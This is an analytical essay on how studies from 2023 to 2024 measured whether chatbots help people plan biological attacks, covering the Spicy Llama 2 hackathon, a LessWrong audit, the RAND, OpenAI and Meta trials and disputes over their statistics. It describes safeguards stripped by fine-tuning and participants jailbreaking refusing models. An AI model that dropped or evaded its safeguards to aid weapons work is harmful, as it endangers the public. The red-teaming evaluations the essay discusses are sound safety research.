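In October 2023 Gopal and colleagues, including Esvelt and Emily Soice, who had both worked on the MIT classroom exercise, published an experiment on open weights. They recruited 17 people around Boston, from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, none of whom specialised in virology. The participants had one to three hours to find out how to obtain a virus that had caused a past pandemic. The researchers chose one that they thought, after talking to specialists, had about a 95% chance of failing to spread today.

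Participants questioned Meta's own chat version of the largest Llama 2 and a copy nicknamed "Spicy". An outside developer had removed Spicy's safeguards, and the researchers had also trained it on published virology papers. The researchers told participants to be open about their pretended evil intentions. The safeguards of 2023 were easy to fool with innocent-sounding questions but worked quite well against a self-declared terrorist, so this openness let the researchers imitate a future model with reliable safeguards and see what removing them would do. Eleven of the 17 participants closely followed the instruction to be open.

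Meta's version almost always refused, but Spicy nearly always tried to answer. All but one participant found Spicy much more helpful. To score the results, the researchers privately drew up a checklist of the information needed for each possible route. No participant got all the information for any route, although one "came very close". The models also wasted participants' time by inventing facts and references.

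The hackathon's comparison therefore measured the effect of removing safeguards. To measure uplift, the researchers would have needed people doing the same task with only the internet. The omission was more serious because they had compiled their checklist from public sources, so an expert could find every item without a chatbot. Nobody knows how many items a beginner with a search engine would have found in three hours.

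When participants missed something, the researchers asked Spicy for it themselves and found that it could supply the information if asked the right question. They also reported that it could guide a user along the easiest route in 30 minutes, provided the user could recognise wrong answers. Like the box at the White House, these tests showed what a chatbot could do for someone who already understood the subject.

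As in the classroom paper, the abstract went further than the results. Gopal and colleagues wrote in it that Spicy had given some participants "nearly all key information", and that releasing more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons "no matter how robustly safeguarded". Their argument depended on future models giving an attacker substantial help and on anyone being able to remove the safeguards from open weights. The hackathon was good evidence that safeguards of the kind Meta used were easy to remove. It provided very little evidence about how much future models would help an attacker, and the researchers inferred this from the general rate of progress in AI.

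They anticipated the objection that people could find the same information elsewhere, and replied that chatbots make it easier to understand and that people are more likely to attempt something that looks easy. This claim about uplift is plausible, but they could have tested it by including a group that used only the internet. They also conceded that current models had "arguably" not reached the point at which open release does more harm than good, but added, "Future models will."

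Gopal and colleagues proposed a less drastic policy than their abstract suggests. The owner of a nuclear power plant is liable for the damage it causes, whoever is at fault, and they wanted a similar rule for developers who release a model's weights or fail to protect them from theft. Above a set number of deaths or amount of damage, the developer would be liable even if someone else had modified the model and misused it. Developers would have to insure themselves or face severe criminal penalties. Insurers would then have a reason to pay for good evaluations, and a model that could not contribute to a catastrophe would cost almost nothing to insure.

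### The audit

In early November 2023, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn published *Propaganda or Science*, a long review on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people who worry about AI. 1a3orn (2023) followed up every citation on biological risk in the paper by Seger and colleagues and also reviewed the hackathon.

1a3orn argued that anyone who wanted to restrict open models because of biological weapons should have evidence both that a model provides information people can't easily get elsewhere and that a lack of information is what stops people from making such weapons. To illustrate the second point, 1a3orn noted that the main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is probably refined uranium, so governments control uranium rather than physics textbooks. If knowledge made up 0.1% of the difficulty of making a biological weapon, a chatbot could remove no more than 0.1% of it.

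These tests address much of the question of marginal risk, but passing them would not have satisfied 1a3orn, who also wanted policymakers to weigh the harm against the possible benefits of open models, such as helping to cure cancer.

The citations were background sources, material from AI companies, and work by researchers writing about biological risk. The background sources included papers on AI systems that did chemistry using specialised software. In one of these, experts had built 17 tools for the model, and 1a3orn doubted that anyone able to set up such a system would need the model's help.

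| Cited work | What Seger and colleagues cited it for | What 1a3orn found there |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's document on GPT-4 | GPT-4 could re-engineer known harmful compounds | The compounds were publicly available online |
| The same document | A tester used GPT-4 to design a new molecule and order it | The tester had added four specialised tools, and the product resembled a cancer drug |
| Anthropic's post on red teaming | Tests found "significant potential for biosecurity risks" | A summary judgement without published data, which called the effects "likely small today" |
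| *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* | Models could make known weapons easier for non-experts to obtain | No experiment, and an open question whether chatbots teach better than search engines |
| Soice and colleagues | Models could reduce the expertise that dangerous research requires | No group without chatbots |

1a3orn thought Anthropic's statements were the best of the evidence and counted them as "more than zero evidence", but not as a sound basis for law, because nobody outside the company could examine the data. The rest of the biological case relied on the MIT classroom exercise. Other works that Seger and colleagues cited also cited that exercise, so a reader could mistake several footnotes for independent findings, a result 1a3orn called "an illusion of evidence".

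The table is slightly unfair to Seger and colleagues. They did quote Anthropic's view that the effects were small in 2023, though not in the same section as the phrase about significant potential, and most of their claims about biology contained "could" or "may". But 1a3orn was right that a citation should support the claim it follows, and that a paper that leaves a question open does not help answer it.

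1a3orn parodied the researchers' ease-of-use defence of the hackathon by replacing chatbots with Google search, warning that Google simplifies information for non-experts and spares them from searching through printed journals. This is as true of Google as of chatbots, but few people would ban search engines because of it, so ease of use alone can't justify a restriction. An advocate has to estimate how much easier the task becomes.

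1a3orn also noticed that the team had revised its paper on 1 November to say that training Spicy on virology papers had not made it appreciably better, without including the test behind that statement. In 1a3orn's view, this implied that a model trained without virology would be safe to release, because nobody could cheaply add the missing knowledge afterwards. A single attempt that cost about $20 is too little evidence for that conclusion. The attempt does bear on the phrase "no matter how robustly safeguarded", since the hackathon tested only safeguards added by fine-tuning. One reader of the audit suggested leaving dangerous material out of the original training text, which would be far more expensive to reverse. Gopal and colleagues had not tested a model built that way.

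The harshest charge was that this was advocacy posing as science. Much of the work 1a3orn criticised had come from organisations or people funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation associated with the effective altruism movement. 1a3orn listed about $1.4 million for SecureBio, where several of the hackathon's authors worked, and at least $5 million over the years for the Centre for the Governance of AI. 1a3orn suggested that the foundation might have paid for honest research that happened to lack control groups, or might have got what it wanted, "science" good enough for a footnote in a paper that had already reached its conclusion. 1a3orn allowed that the truth might lie in between, but maintained that experiments without a control group could never have found open models to be safe.

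### The replies

One of the hackathon paper's authors conceded the main point in the discussion below *Propaganda or Science*. The team had considered a Google control group but decided against it, for reasons the author did not give. The author agreed that a control would have made the study much more rigorous, and that without one, the idea that current open models significantly increase the risk from non-experts "does not follow from the paper".

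The same author still thought that future open models would make pathogens easier to obtain. They saw chatbots as cheap expert tutors as well as stores of information. They recalled that when they were new to laboratory work, most of the questions they asked senior students were about which procedure to use. A chatbot could now answer many of those questions. The author challenged sceptics to bet that language models would have almost no effect on biology research in general over the next three to ten years. They argued that anyone unwilling to make that bet should explain why weapons would be different.

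This was a better argument than the hackathon because it did not depend on what Llama 2 could do. It also exposed an inconsistency in the audit, in which 1a3orn counted future cancer cures among the benefits of open AI but judged the dangers mainly by present evidence. But the bet does not settle how large the effect on weapons would be, since a tool can speed up professional laboratories without bringing a beginner close to success. Another reader, who had a degree in molecular biology, thought most of the barriers were practical and that anyone able to follow a chatbot's complicated instructions could probably learn from other sources too.

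Some readers objected that 1a3orn had misstated the proposals. The user elifland quoted a footnote to show that Seger and colleagues had not recommended a ban on current open models. Another user, aogara, pointed out that the hackathon paper had asked for liability and insurance rather than for making open models a crime. Both corrections are accurate, and 1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to the distinction between current and future models. But 1a3orn pointed out that the footnote conflicted with the advice to assume that the next generation could be dangerous.

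1a3orn predicted that the insurance scheme would in practice be a ban, just as compulsory catastrophe insurance in 1995 would have prevented nearly all open-source software. Insurers usually set prices from past losses, and there were none, so they might well have charged a great deal or refused cover. Gopal and colleagues had assumed that evaluations would fill this gap, but an insurer could not have used their own evaluation to work out how much risk Llama 2 added beyond what was already on the internet.

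One reader complained that nobody serious was claiming that current models posed a significant biological risk. Another replied that a co-author of the hackathon paper had claimed that same week that the release of Llama 2 had harmed everyone on Earth. The first reader welcomed disagreement with that claim, and blamed some in the AI safety community for being vague about which models they meant. Tristan Harris had also told senators about a model that anyone could already download, so supporters of open models had some reason to think that people wanted to restrict the models they were using.

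A SecureBio employee thought that 1a3orn had ignored information hazards in judging biosecurity researchers' behaviour. These researchers often have evidence that they think would be dangerous to publish, such as realistic routes for a non-expert. The employee acknowledged that such evidence is weak because outsiders can't correct someone who has misinterpreted a secret example. 1a3orn replied that an organisation seeking laws on the basis of secrets must be "absolutely above reproach" in everything it does show, and should pay trusted critics to work with it. The employee noted that governments often pass security laws on the basis of secret intelligence, but was enthusiastic about the proposal.

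Secrecy explains why Gopal and colleagues withheld their checklist and most of their chat logs, but not why they had no control group. They could have given some participants only the internet, scored them against the same secret checklist, and published only the two groups' totals. The hackathon author pointed out that the team could still run such a group, because the paper had omitted most of the details.

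The accusation about funding held up worst. An employee of another organisation funded by Open Philanthropy said they had never known the foundation to ask for a particular result. The foundation had also funded the Future of Humanity Institute, where a researcher had written the paper that 1a3orn cited to show that knowledge is not the main obstacle. Another reader agreed that the testing of models for biological risk looked biased, but thought 1a3orn had gone too far in accusing Seger and colleagues of vastly misrepresenting the evidence. The funding pattern doesn't show that anyone distorted a result, but together with the overlap in authors it shows that the cited sources were less independent than they looked.

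1a3orn had also treated the paper by Seger and colleagues as representative of the field because people in AI policy had praised it. One reader replied that the four people cited were all co-authors. A co-author added that the four had mostly written that they were pleased to have contributed, but considered the criticism of the biological sources valid and welcomed it. The hackathon author hoped that more rigorous studies, from RAND and others, would clarify the risk within months.

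## January to December 2024: The studies that measured uplift

RAND published its final results on 25 January 2024, and OpenAI followed with a larger study six days later. Both studies gave some participants a language model and others only the internet, a comparison missing from the classroom exercise and the hackathon. Neither found a statistically significant difference, and people soon disagreed about what the results meant.

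### RAND's fifteen teams

Mouton and colleagues divided 45 researchers into 15 teams of three. Eighteen of the researchers came from Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that had questioned Anthropic's model, and the rest from RAND. Twelve teams took part in the main experiment, which used four fictional scenarios. The attackers were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilise a region and a private military company. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a chatbot (model A), and one had the internet and a different chatbot (model B). RAND did not name the models, which dated from the summer of 2023. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write an attack plan.

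Four experts in biology and four in security then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (without flaws). They scored the biology and the operation separately, and the researchers took the square root of the two scores' product. A plan that scored 5 on one and 1 on the other got 2.2 overall, while a plan that scored 3 on both got 3. Penalizing lopsided plans this way seems sensible, because an attack needs both parts to work.

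| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

On average, the teams with model A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams (p = 0.87), and the teams with model B scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25). The p-value is the chance of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model has no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so neither difference was significant. The experts did not rate any of the plans as satisfactory.

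Each figure in the table comes from a single team, so one unusual team can skew a comparison. The internet-only team in scenario 4 scored lowest of the four internet-only teams and spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise. Both models look helpful in scenario 4 partly because that team was their only comparison.

RAND added three more teams to scenario 3. Two of them had relevant operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. Using a model, they scored 2.12 and 1.25, among the lowest scores in the study. These two teams were the closest RAND came to testing the novices the public was worried about, but no similar team worked with the internet alone, so nobody can tell what effect, if any, the models had.

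The last team was skilled at getting around a chatbot's safeguards but had no background in biology or operations. Its plan scored 5.24, the highest of all. Mouton and colleagues examined the chat logs, interviewed the team and concluded that its success came from careful reading of the scientific literature, not from the model. The score may also be slightly high, because only four experts judged this plan and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

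The safeguards affected the main result too. Model A refused many detailed questions, and most teams using it went back to searching the internet. Model B answered more readily, but its teams lost time checking its answers. RAND acknowledged that it had tested the models only with their safeguards in place, while the dispute over open weights centred on models with their safeguards removed.

The final scores did not support Casagrande's December statement to senators that teams with a model planned the operational side significantly better. In the published report, teams with model A scored 0.88 points higher on that side (p = 0.14) and teams with model B scored 0.25 points lower, but neither difference was significant.

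### OpenAI's hundred participants

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 100 people. Half had doctorates in biology and professional laboratory experience, and the other half were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people from each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other 25 to use only the internet.

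Participants worked alone for up to five hours on five written tasks, which Gryphon designed to cover an attack from the first idea to release. Each task concerned a different biological agent, so nobody could combine the answers into one plan. Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored each answer out of ten for accuracy, completeness and innovation. The researchers also recorded how long each task took and asked participants how difficult they found it.

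Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. The gains in completeness were 0.82 and 0.41 points. None of these differences was statistically significant under the test OpenAI used. OpenAI suspected that the gain in completeness came partly from the chatbot writing out every detail, which people taking notes from web searches often don't do.

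In 2023 OpenAI had identified GPT-4's main danger as the time it would save a user. The new study found no evidence that GPT-4 saved time, and participants with access to it did not find the tasks any easier. The researchers were surprised by how much dangerous information was already online. They concluded that a lack of laboratory access or expertise was more likely to hold people back than a lack of information.

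OpenAI gave the experts a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the ordinary version, and OpenAI noticed that they spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. The experts may have gained more because they knew which questions to ask or because their version did not refuse to answer them. The study cannot separate these explanations, and they support different policies. If the missing safeguards explain the experts' larger gain, then the ordinary version's safeguards limited how much it helped the students, and releasing a model's weights would remove that protection.

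The students, whose median age was 25, were also more experienced than OpenAI had intended, so it declined to draw strong conclusions about how much GPT-4 would help students in general. GPT-4 could not browse the web or run data analysis during the study. The five-hour limit probably mattered less, since only two of the 100 participants ran out of time.

### The dispute over OpenAI's statistics

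OpenAI compared people with and without GPT-4 on five measures, for five tasks and two groups, making 50 comparisons. At the usual threshold of 0.05, two or three would be expected to look significant by chance even if GPT-4 made no difference. The Bonferroni correction guards against such false alarms by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons. OpenAI applied a correction of this kind, which would have lowered the threshold to 0.001 if it covered all 50 comparisons, and no difference was significant. In a footnote, OpenAI added that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure, without a correction.

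Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected to the correction. He wrote that it exists to restrain "fishing expeditions", in which a researcher runs many tests without a clear hypothesis and reports whichever one succeeds. OpenAI had begun with an obvious question, whether a language model makes people more accurate, and could have answered it with one test. He thought OpenAI had probably made an honest mistake, but one that hid a result that should have worried people. He also criticised news reports that treated the study as reassuring.

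Marcus was right that the correction was severe, especially for overlapping measures such as accuracy and completeness, which graders scored on the same answers. But deciding that total accuracy was the main test after seeing all the results also gives a researcher some room to choose a favourable one. Researchers usually avoid this by naming the main test before collecting data, as Marcus recommended for a follow-up study with more experts.

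Some of Marcus's other arguments were weaker. On one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with one of the 25 without it. Marcus noted that on one interpretation GPT-4 had made experts four times as likely to succeed. But if GPT-4 had no effect and five of the 50 experts would have reached that score anyway, chance would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about one time in six. He had also chosen that task from several, a practice that corrections for multiple comparisons are meant to discourage.

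He also pointed out that experts with GPT-4 did better than the others on all five tasks by this measure, and compared this to tossing five coins and getting five tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so the results are not as independent as five coin tosses. If the GPT-4 group happened to include a few more of the able biologists, it would probably have done better on every task.

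OpenAI's own interpretation was closer to Marcus's than much of the publicity suggested. It concluded that GPT-4 without safeguards "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats". It also warned that standard statistics are designed to prevent false alarms, although missing a real danger may be much worse in this field. But its summary described the uplift as "at most" mild, and many readers remembered only that. Despite its title, the forum post *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability* said that the study was too small to detect small effects.

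### Null results and statistical power

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. It rises with the number of participants and the size of the effect, and falls as the significance threshold becomes stricter. Researchers usually aim for 80%. A study with much lower power can easily produce a null result even when the effect exists.

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers express effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores are spread. If a chatbot raises scores by half a standard deviation, the average person with the chatbot does better than about 69% of people without it. Statisticians conventionally call an effect of 0.2 standard deviations small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.

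For two groups of *n* people each, the smallest effect that an ordinary test has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly 2.8 × √(2/*n*) standard deviations. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection. With OpenAI's 25 people per group, the formula gives 0.79, or 0.81 after adjusting for the small groups, so an ordinary test would reliably detect only a large effect.

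OpenAI used one-sided tests, which look only for an improvement and so detect it more easily. The correction for multiple comparisons made improvements harder to detect, and its effect was much larger. The table gives the approximate chance of detecting an effect on a single measure with 25 people in each group.

| True effect, in standard deviations | Ordinary two-sided test | One-sided test | One-sided test corrected for 50 comparisons |
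|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (small) | 11% | 17% | 1% |
| 0.5 (moderate) | 41% | 54% | 8% |
| 0.8 (large) | 79% | 87% | 34% |

An ordinary test would usually have missed a moderate effect, and a fully corrected one would almost always have missed it. OpenAI would have needed about 64 people in each group, or 256 in all, for an ordinary test to have an 80% chance of detecting such an effect.

If OpenAI's footnote refers to the experts, their gain in total accuracy must have been at least about half a standard deviation, because a smaller difference between groups of 25 could not have passed even the uncorrected one-sided test. OpenAI therefore probably saw a moderate gain among experts, the size of effect its method was most likely to dismiss. Small studies also produce moderate differences by luck, so the gain may not have been real.

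RAND's study had even less statistical power. Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample could detect a change of about 1.0 point, and that they would need ten times as many teams to detect a difference of 0.22, the average amount by which teams with models scored lower. They would probably have needed nearer twenty times as many, because the required sample size rises with the inverse square of the difference to be detected. The 1.0 figure also overstates the study's power, because a measured difference of that size would only just have been significant. If models had really improved plans by one point, the study would have missed the improvement about half the time.

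RAND's published scores give a 95% confidence interval, a range of effects reasonably compatible with the results, from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better. An improvement of 0.8 would have raised the average plan from 3.5 to about 4.3, and a plan that scores 4 on RAND's scale has multiple flaws. The interval supports RAND's reassurance better than the p-value does, because it suggests that even a fairly optimistic estimate of the models' help would have left a typical plan in poor shape. This conclusion applies only to the kinds of teams, scenarios and models that RAND tested.

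In March 2024, Walsh wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the same differences might have been significant with many more participants. He also thought that both organisations had overstated their conclusions. RAND announced that language models did not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group, although it had tested only the writing of plans. OpenAI wrote about uplift in "biological threat creation", although it had tested only whether people could find information. Mouton and colleagues were more careful in the RAND report itself, concluding that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

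The studies were small for good reasons. OpenAI said that each new participant learns something about making biological threats, so a larger sample spreads dangerous information to more people. Participants, graders and security were also expensive. Walsh noted that OpenAI paid its experts $100 an hour.

Marcus pointed out that no study can prove an effect is exactly zero, so adding participants would not have been enough. A study can show that an effect is probably too small to matter, but only if researchers first decide how large an effect would matter. OpenAI used a score of 8 out of 10 as a rough sign of concern but could not set a firm threshold, admitting that nobody knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous. The scoring made this harder to judge because, as Walsh observed, a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps, even correct ones. Two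 people with the same low score might therefore know very different amounts.

### The developers' tests

Meta tested Llama 3 for uplift before releasing the weights. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which Meta published in July 2024, describes teams of two who had six hours to plan a fictional biological or chemical attack. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience in science or operations. Control teams used only the internet. The rest also had Llama 3, which could search the web, run code and consult hundreds of scientific papers that Meta had loaded in advance. These tools made the test more realistic than OpenAI's, in which GPT-4 had none.

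Experts scored each plan at four stages of an attack and discussed their disagreements. Meta found no significant uplift overall, for either size of model, or for either kind of attack. It concluded that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

Meta said it had run a preliminary study to make sure the sample was large enough. That was better practice than RAND's or OpenAI's, but Meta's account of the test omits the number of teams and the size of the differences, so readers can't tell which effects it could have detected. The account also omits whether Meta had removed the model's safeguards for the test, which matters more for Llama 3 than for GPT-4 because Llama 3 is an open-weight model.

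Meta also ran a hacking test in which 62 of its employees tried one challenge with only the internet, then a different challenge with both the internet and Llama 3. Neither the experts nor the novices improved significantly. Because everyone used the model second, any difference could also have come from practice, tiredness or a harder second challenge.

Anthropic tested its Claude 3 models in 2024 and reported "minor uplift", according to Peppin and colleagues. They complained that the company had not fully reported its methods or the statistical significance of the result. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) lists the test as a controlled trial of 30 experts in three groups that found no significant uplift. If the groups were equal, each had ten people, so the trial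 could have reliably detected only a very large effect.

Walsh worried about the conflict of interest when a company pays for a study of its own product, especially if the results will inform regulation. But he noted that paying an independent institute does not solve the problem, because outsiders may not get access to unreleased models or versions without safeguards. RAND, which was independent of the developers, used models that refused many of its teams' questions. OpenAI could give its experts a version that didn't refuse, but it was judging its own product.

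The tests were also less independent of one another than they appeared. Peppin and colleagues found that Gryphon had been involved in the studies by RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic. It supplied both participants and judges for RAND's study, and Casagrande co-wrote OpenAI's. Any blind spot in Gryphon's task design would probably have affected several of the studies. But Gryphon probably did not want null results, since Casagrande had been warning senators about the risk only a few weeks before the results were published.

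### What written tests could not measure

All these tests measured whether people could write better plans or answers. None involved laboratory work, which a trial reported in 2026 did examine. The tests could therefore have overstated or understated the risk. People who write better plans or answers may do no better in the laboratory, where OpenAI thought the more serious obstacles lay. But a chatbot might help most with problems that arise during laboratory work, which people don't encounter in a written test.

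The participants were not typical attackers either. RAND's main teams usually included someone who knew biology and someone who knew language models, and OpenAI's students had all studied biology. Meta's untrained teams were closer to the complete beginners in the public warnings, but Meta did not publish their scores separately. Mouton and colleagues also suggested that their researchers might have imitated real attackers poorly. A terrorism database they cited recorded only 36 attacks with a biological weapon among more than 209,000 attacks over 50 years, so studies have few real cases to imitate, and typical attackers may be a poor guide to exceptional ones.

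Marcus argued that a single malicious expert who succeeds with a chatbot's help would be enough for a disaster, even if most people gain nothing. His argument explains why a small average effect could matter, but it does not show that any such person exists. Because averages can hide exceptional cases, RAND's average score of 3.5 does not measure the most dangerous result a team could achieve with a model. RAND's best team scored well above that average, apparently without much help from the model.

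The tests were strong enough to undermine the boldest claims of 2023. Chatbots of that year did not enable ordinary groups to write a workable plan, and did not produce large, obvious gains over using the internet alone. If GPT-4 had made bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy", as Vox claimed in its headline, a study with 25 people per group should have shown it. The tests could not rule out a moderate benefit to experts, or to people using a model with its safeguards removed, and they gave no evidence about later models.

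### The two reviews

On 27 February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues published a list of steps for showing marginal risk, which others then used in the debate over open models. They applied the list to seven earlier analyses of how people might misuse those models, each covering a different danger. They found six incomplete, and four gave no evidence that open models added to the risk.

The biological example was Gopal and colleagues' hackathon with the uncensored Llama 2. Kapoor and colleagues judged that the hackathon paper omitted four of the six steps: describing the existing risk, giving evidence of an increase in it, considering how easily people could defend against the increase, and stating its assumptions and uncertainties. The verdict on uncertainty seems a little harsh, because Gopal and colleagues had admitted that the open models of 2023 had arguably not yet done more harm than good.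 The criticism about missing evidence agrees with 1a3orn's audit.

Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong, but cannot show by itself that open models have increased the risk. They also showed that the method could be used to identify a danger as well as dismiss one. They judged that open models added little risk when people used them to search for flaws in software, but considerable risk when people used them to make sexual images of others without their consent. They could point to real victims of such images and to open models that anyone could adapt, even on a phone, to depict a particular person, whereas nobody had comparable evidence for biological weapons.

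The method, as its authors acknowledged, does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits and can't assess a danger that nobody has thought of. In a footnote on biology, they reported that RAND and OpenAI had found no significant increase in access to information, and added that information might not be the main obstacle. Their wording was accurate, but a reader who did not know the statistical meaning of "significant" could easily conclude that both studies had found the increase unimportant.

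In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues reviewed four studies of uplift from language models: the MIT classroom exercise and the tests by RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic. They noted that RAND had not tested a model without the internet, but concluded that the language models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk that someone could plan and carry out a biological attack. They based this partly on an estimate that only about 30,000 people in the world had the necessary skills and access to materials.

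The paper's conclusion was reasonable as a judgement about what researchers had shown, but some of its wording was too confident. The caption to its table stated that every study with an internet comparison had found a non-significant increase in risk, but the table listed the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear, and RAND had found a small decrease on average. "Not meaningful" also claimed more than the studies supported, since OpenAI had said it did not know how large an effect would be meaningful.

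Peppin and colleagues also looked at specialised biological tools, AI systems that predict the structure of proteins or design new ones. They found no controlled studies of misuse, and based their judgement on the tools' technical weaknesses and on the expertise and expensive data that they require. They recommended that regulators pay more attention to these tools than to general chatbots, and that researchers study every stage of an attack. They described AI's possible contribution to biological risk as "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", and warned that dismissing it would be irresponsible.

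The two reviews relied on the same few studies, and Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, who led the February paper, also worked on the December one. The reviews therefore did not independently confirm the experiments or each other. Some of the authors also had an interest in the outcome. The February paper's 25 authors included people at Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla AI, which all release or host open models, and the December review's lead author worked for the research arm of Cohere, which builds language models. This does not show that they distorted the evidence, just as funding from Open Philanthropy did not show that Seger or Gopal had. But counting the two experiments and two reviews as four separate findings repeats the mistake that 1a3orn had criticised in the case for regulation.

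The models in the December review's table were already old when it appeared. RAND's dated from the summer of 2023, and OpenAI had tested a June 2023 version of GPT-4. Peppin and colleagues mentioned OpenAI's later finding that o1, a newer model, could help experts with the operational planning involved in reproducing a known biological threat. OpenAI still considered the risk limited, because o1 did not give experts new knowledge or replace the hands-on skills that novices lacked. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices using models newer than any of these, which are now obsolete, were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet.

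## 2024: How opponents of regulation used the results

RAND described the result of its experiment in several ways in January 2024, and opponents of regulation later quoted the boldest. In the abstract, RAND wrote that using existing language models "did not measurably change the risk" of a biological attack. The word "measurably" matters because such a small study could have missed a change. In the key findings, Mouton and colleagues added that they had not measured how far the models fell short of what an attacker would need to know, and that it would be prudent to keep monitoring new models.

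RAND was blunter in its newsletter. *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024) told subscribers that today's models "do not increase the operational risk" of an attack and cannot help anyone plan one. The second claim goes further than the report. One team had told the researchers that its model saved time but offered nothing new, and another had got "a decent amount of information" from its model. The models gave some help, but not enough to raise the scores detectably. RAND did tell subscribers that research should continue as the technology changed.

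The news site DailyAI reported that RAND had "confirmed" the view of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun had suggested that a chatbot might save an attacker a little time compared with a search engine, and had asked whether the attacker would know how to do the laboratory work. RAND's teams only wrote plans, so the study could not confirm anything about laboratory work.

Some people who had shared the warnings of 2023 also shared the null result. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* (Lizka, 2024) summarised the study on the Effective Altruism Forum the day after RAND's announcement. Lizka had probably shared earlier claims in the movement's newsletter, and so thought it important to publicise a negative finding. One reader replied that the study had raised their trust in research on the dangers of language models, but was disappointed that it was getting less attention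 than papers with poor comparisons or none.

### ITIF's charge of an about-face

In *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats*, published on 30 April 2024, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, used the results to argue against regulating too early. It claimed that the scientific, academic and technology communities had made an "about-face" on biological risk, and thought this should be a warning to policymakers.

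ITIF quoted RAND as concluding that the "current generation" of language models does "not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state group. The quotation is accurate, but Walsh had criticised almost the same sentence six weeks earlier as a possible overstatement. ITIF gave no such warning and left out RAND's statement that it had not measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker. Its article also did not mention how few teams RAND had compared or that nobody had tried to carry out a plan.

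ITIF did keep the words "current generation", which limit the claim to models of that time. By December 2025, RAND had published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which takes the opposite position.

ITIF also quoted OpenAI accurately as saying that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", but left out OpenAI's conclusion that a version of GPT-4 without safeguards might help experts find dangerous information. It then wrote that experts had concluded that language models do not "significantly enhance" existing capabilities, which in ordinary English means that the models do not help much. RAND and OpenAI had found no *statistically* significant difference, which did not rule out a moderate benefit to experts.

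The evidence for an about-face is weaker than ITIF's quotations make it seem. ITIF wrote that experts had warned policymakers that chatbots would make bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy", but those words came from a Vox headline. It also wrote that RAND had essentially reversed the tone of its first report, but that report had not claimed that the models helped attackers. ITIF didn't name anyone who had withdrawn a warning.

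ITIF's main example of the early rhetoric was Amodei's testimony to the Senate. ITIF reported his conditions fairly, including the lack of additional guardrails and "the next few years". But his forecast covered two to three years, and only nine months had passed since he spoke. RAND and OpenAI had tested models from the summer of 2023, so their results could show only the starting point of the trend he described. ITIF nevertheless used those results as evidence that such warnings had been mistaken, though it was too early to tell whether his forecast was right.

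ITIF had a stronger case when it argued that a ban on open models would have been a severe overreaction. Nobody had shown that the models of 2023 gave attackers much help, and a ban would have taken them away from everyone else. ITIF said "some experts" had called for one but didn't name them, and Seger and colleagues had not asked for one. ITIF preferred to strengthen existing biosecurity rules, which apply whatever technology an attacker uses.

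### The government's report on open weights

Biosecurity researchers had meanwhile been describing the same results to the government more carefully. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, asked for comments on open-weight models in February 2024 and received 332. One was the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, submitted on 27 March. The centre wrote that, in several small studies, people using leading models had not planned biological attacks "statistically significantly better" than people using search engines, and added that carrying out an attack requires more than planning it.

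The centre then explained why it was still worried. Like Marcus, it pointed out that OpenAI's experts had scored consistently higher with GPT-4, but it said the gains were not statistically significant. Nobody had measured how much a model trained on the relevant scientific literature would help. Laboratories were also automating more of their practical work, which might make a lack of laboratory skill less of an obstacle. The centre concluded that the government should plan for "a reasonable probability" that future open models could give meaningful help to people seeking biological weapons. It asked officials to consider whether narrow export controls might be justified in the future.

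The experts' gains may have been due to chance, but the centre reported the null results correctly, said which models it was worried about and proposed a policy that it could adjust as evidence arrived.

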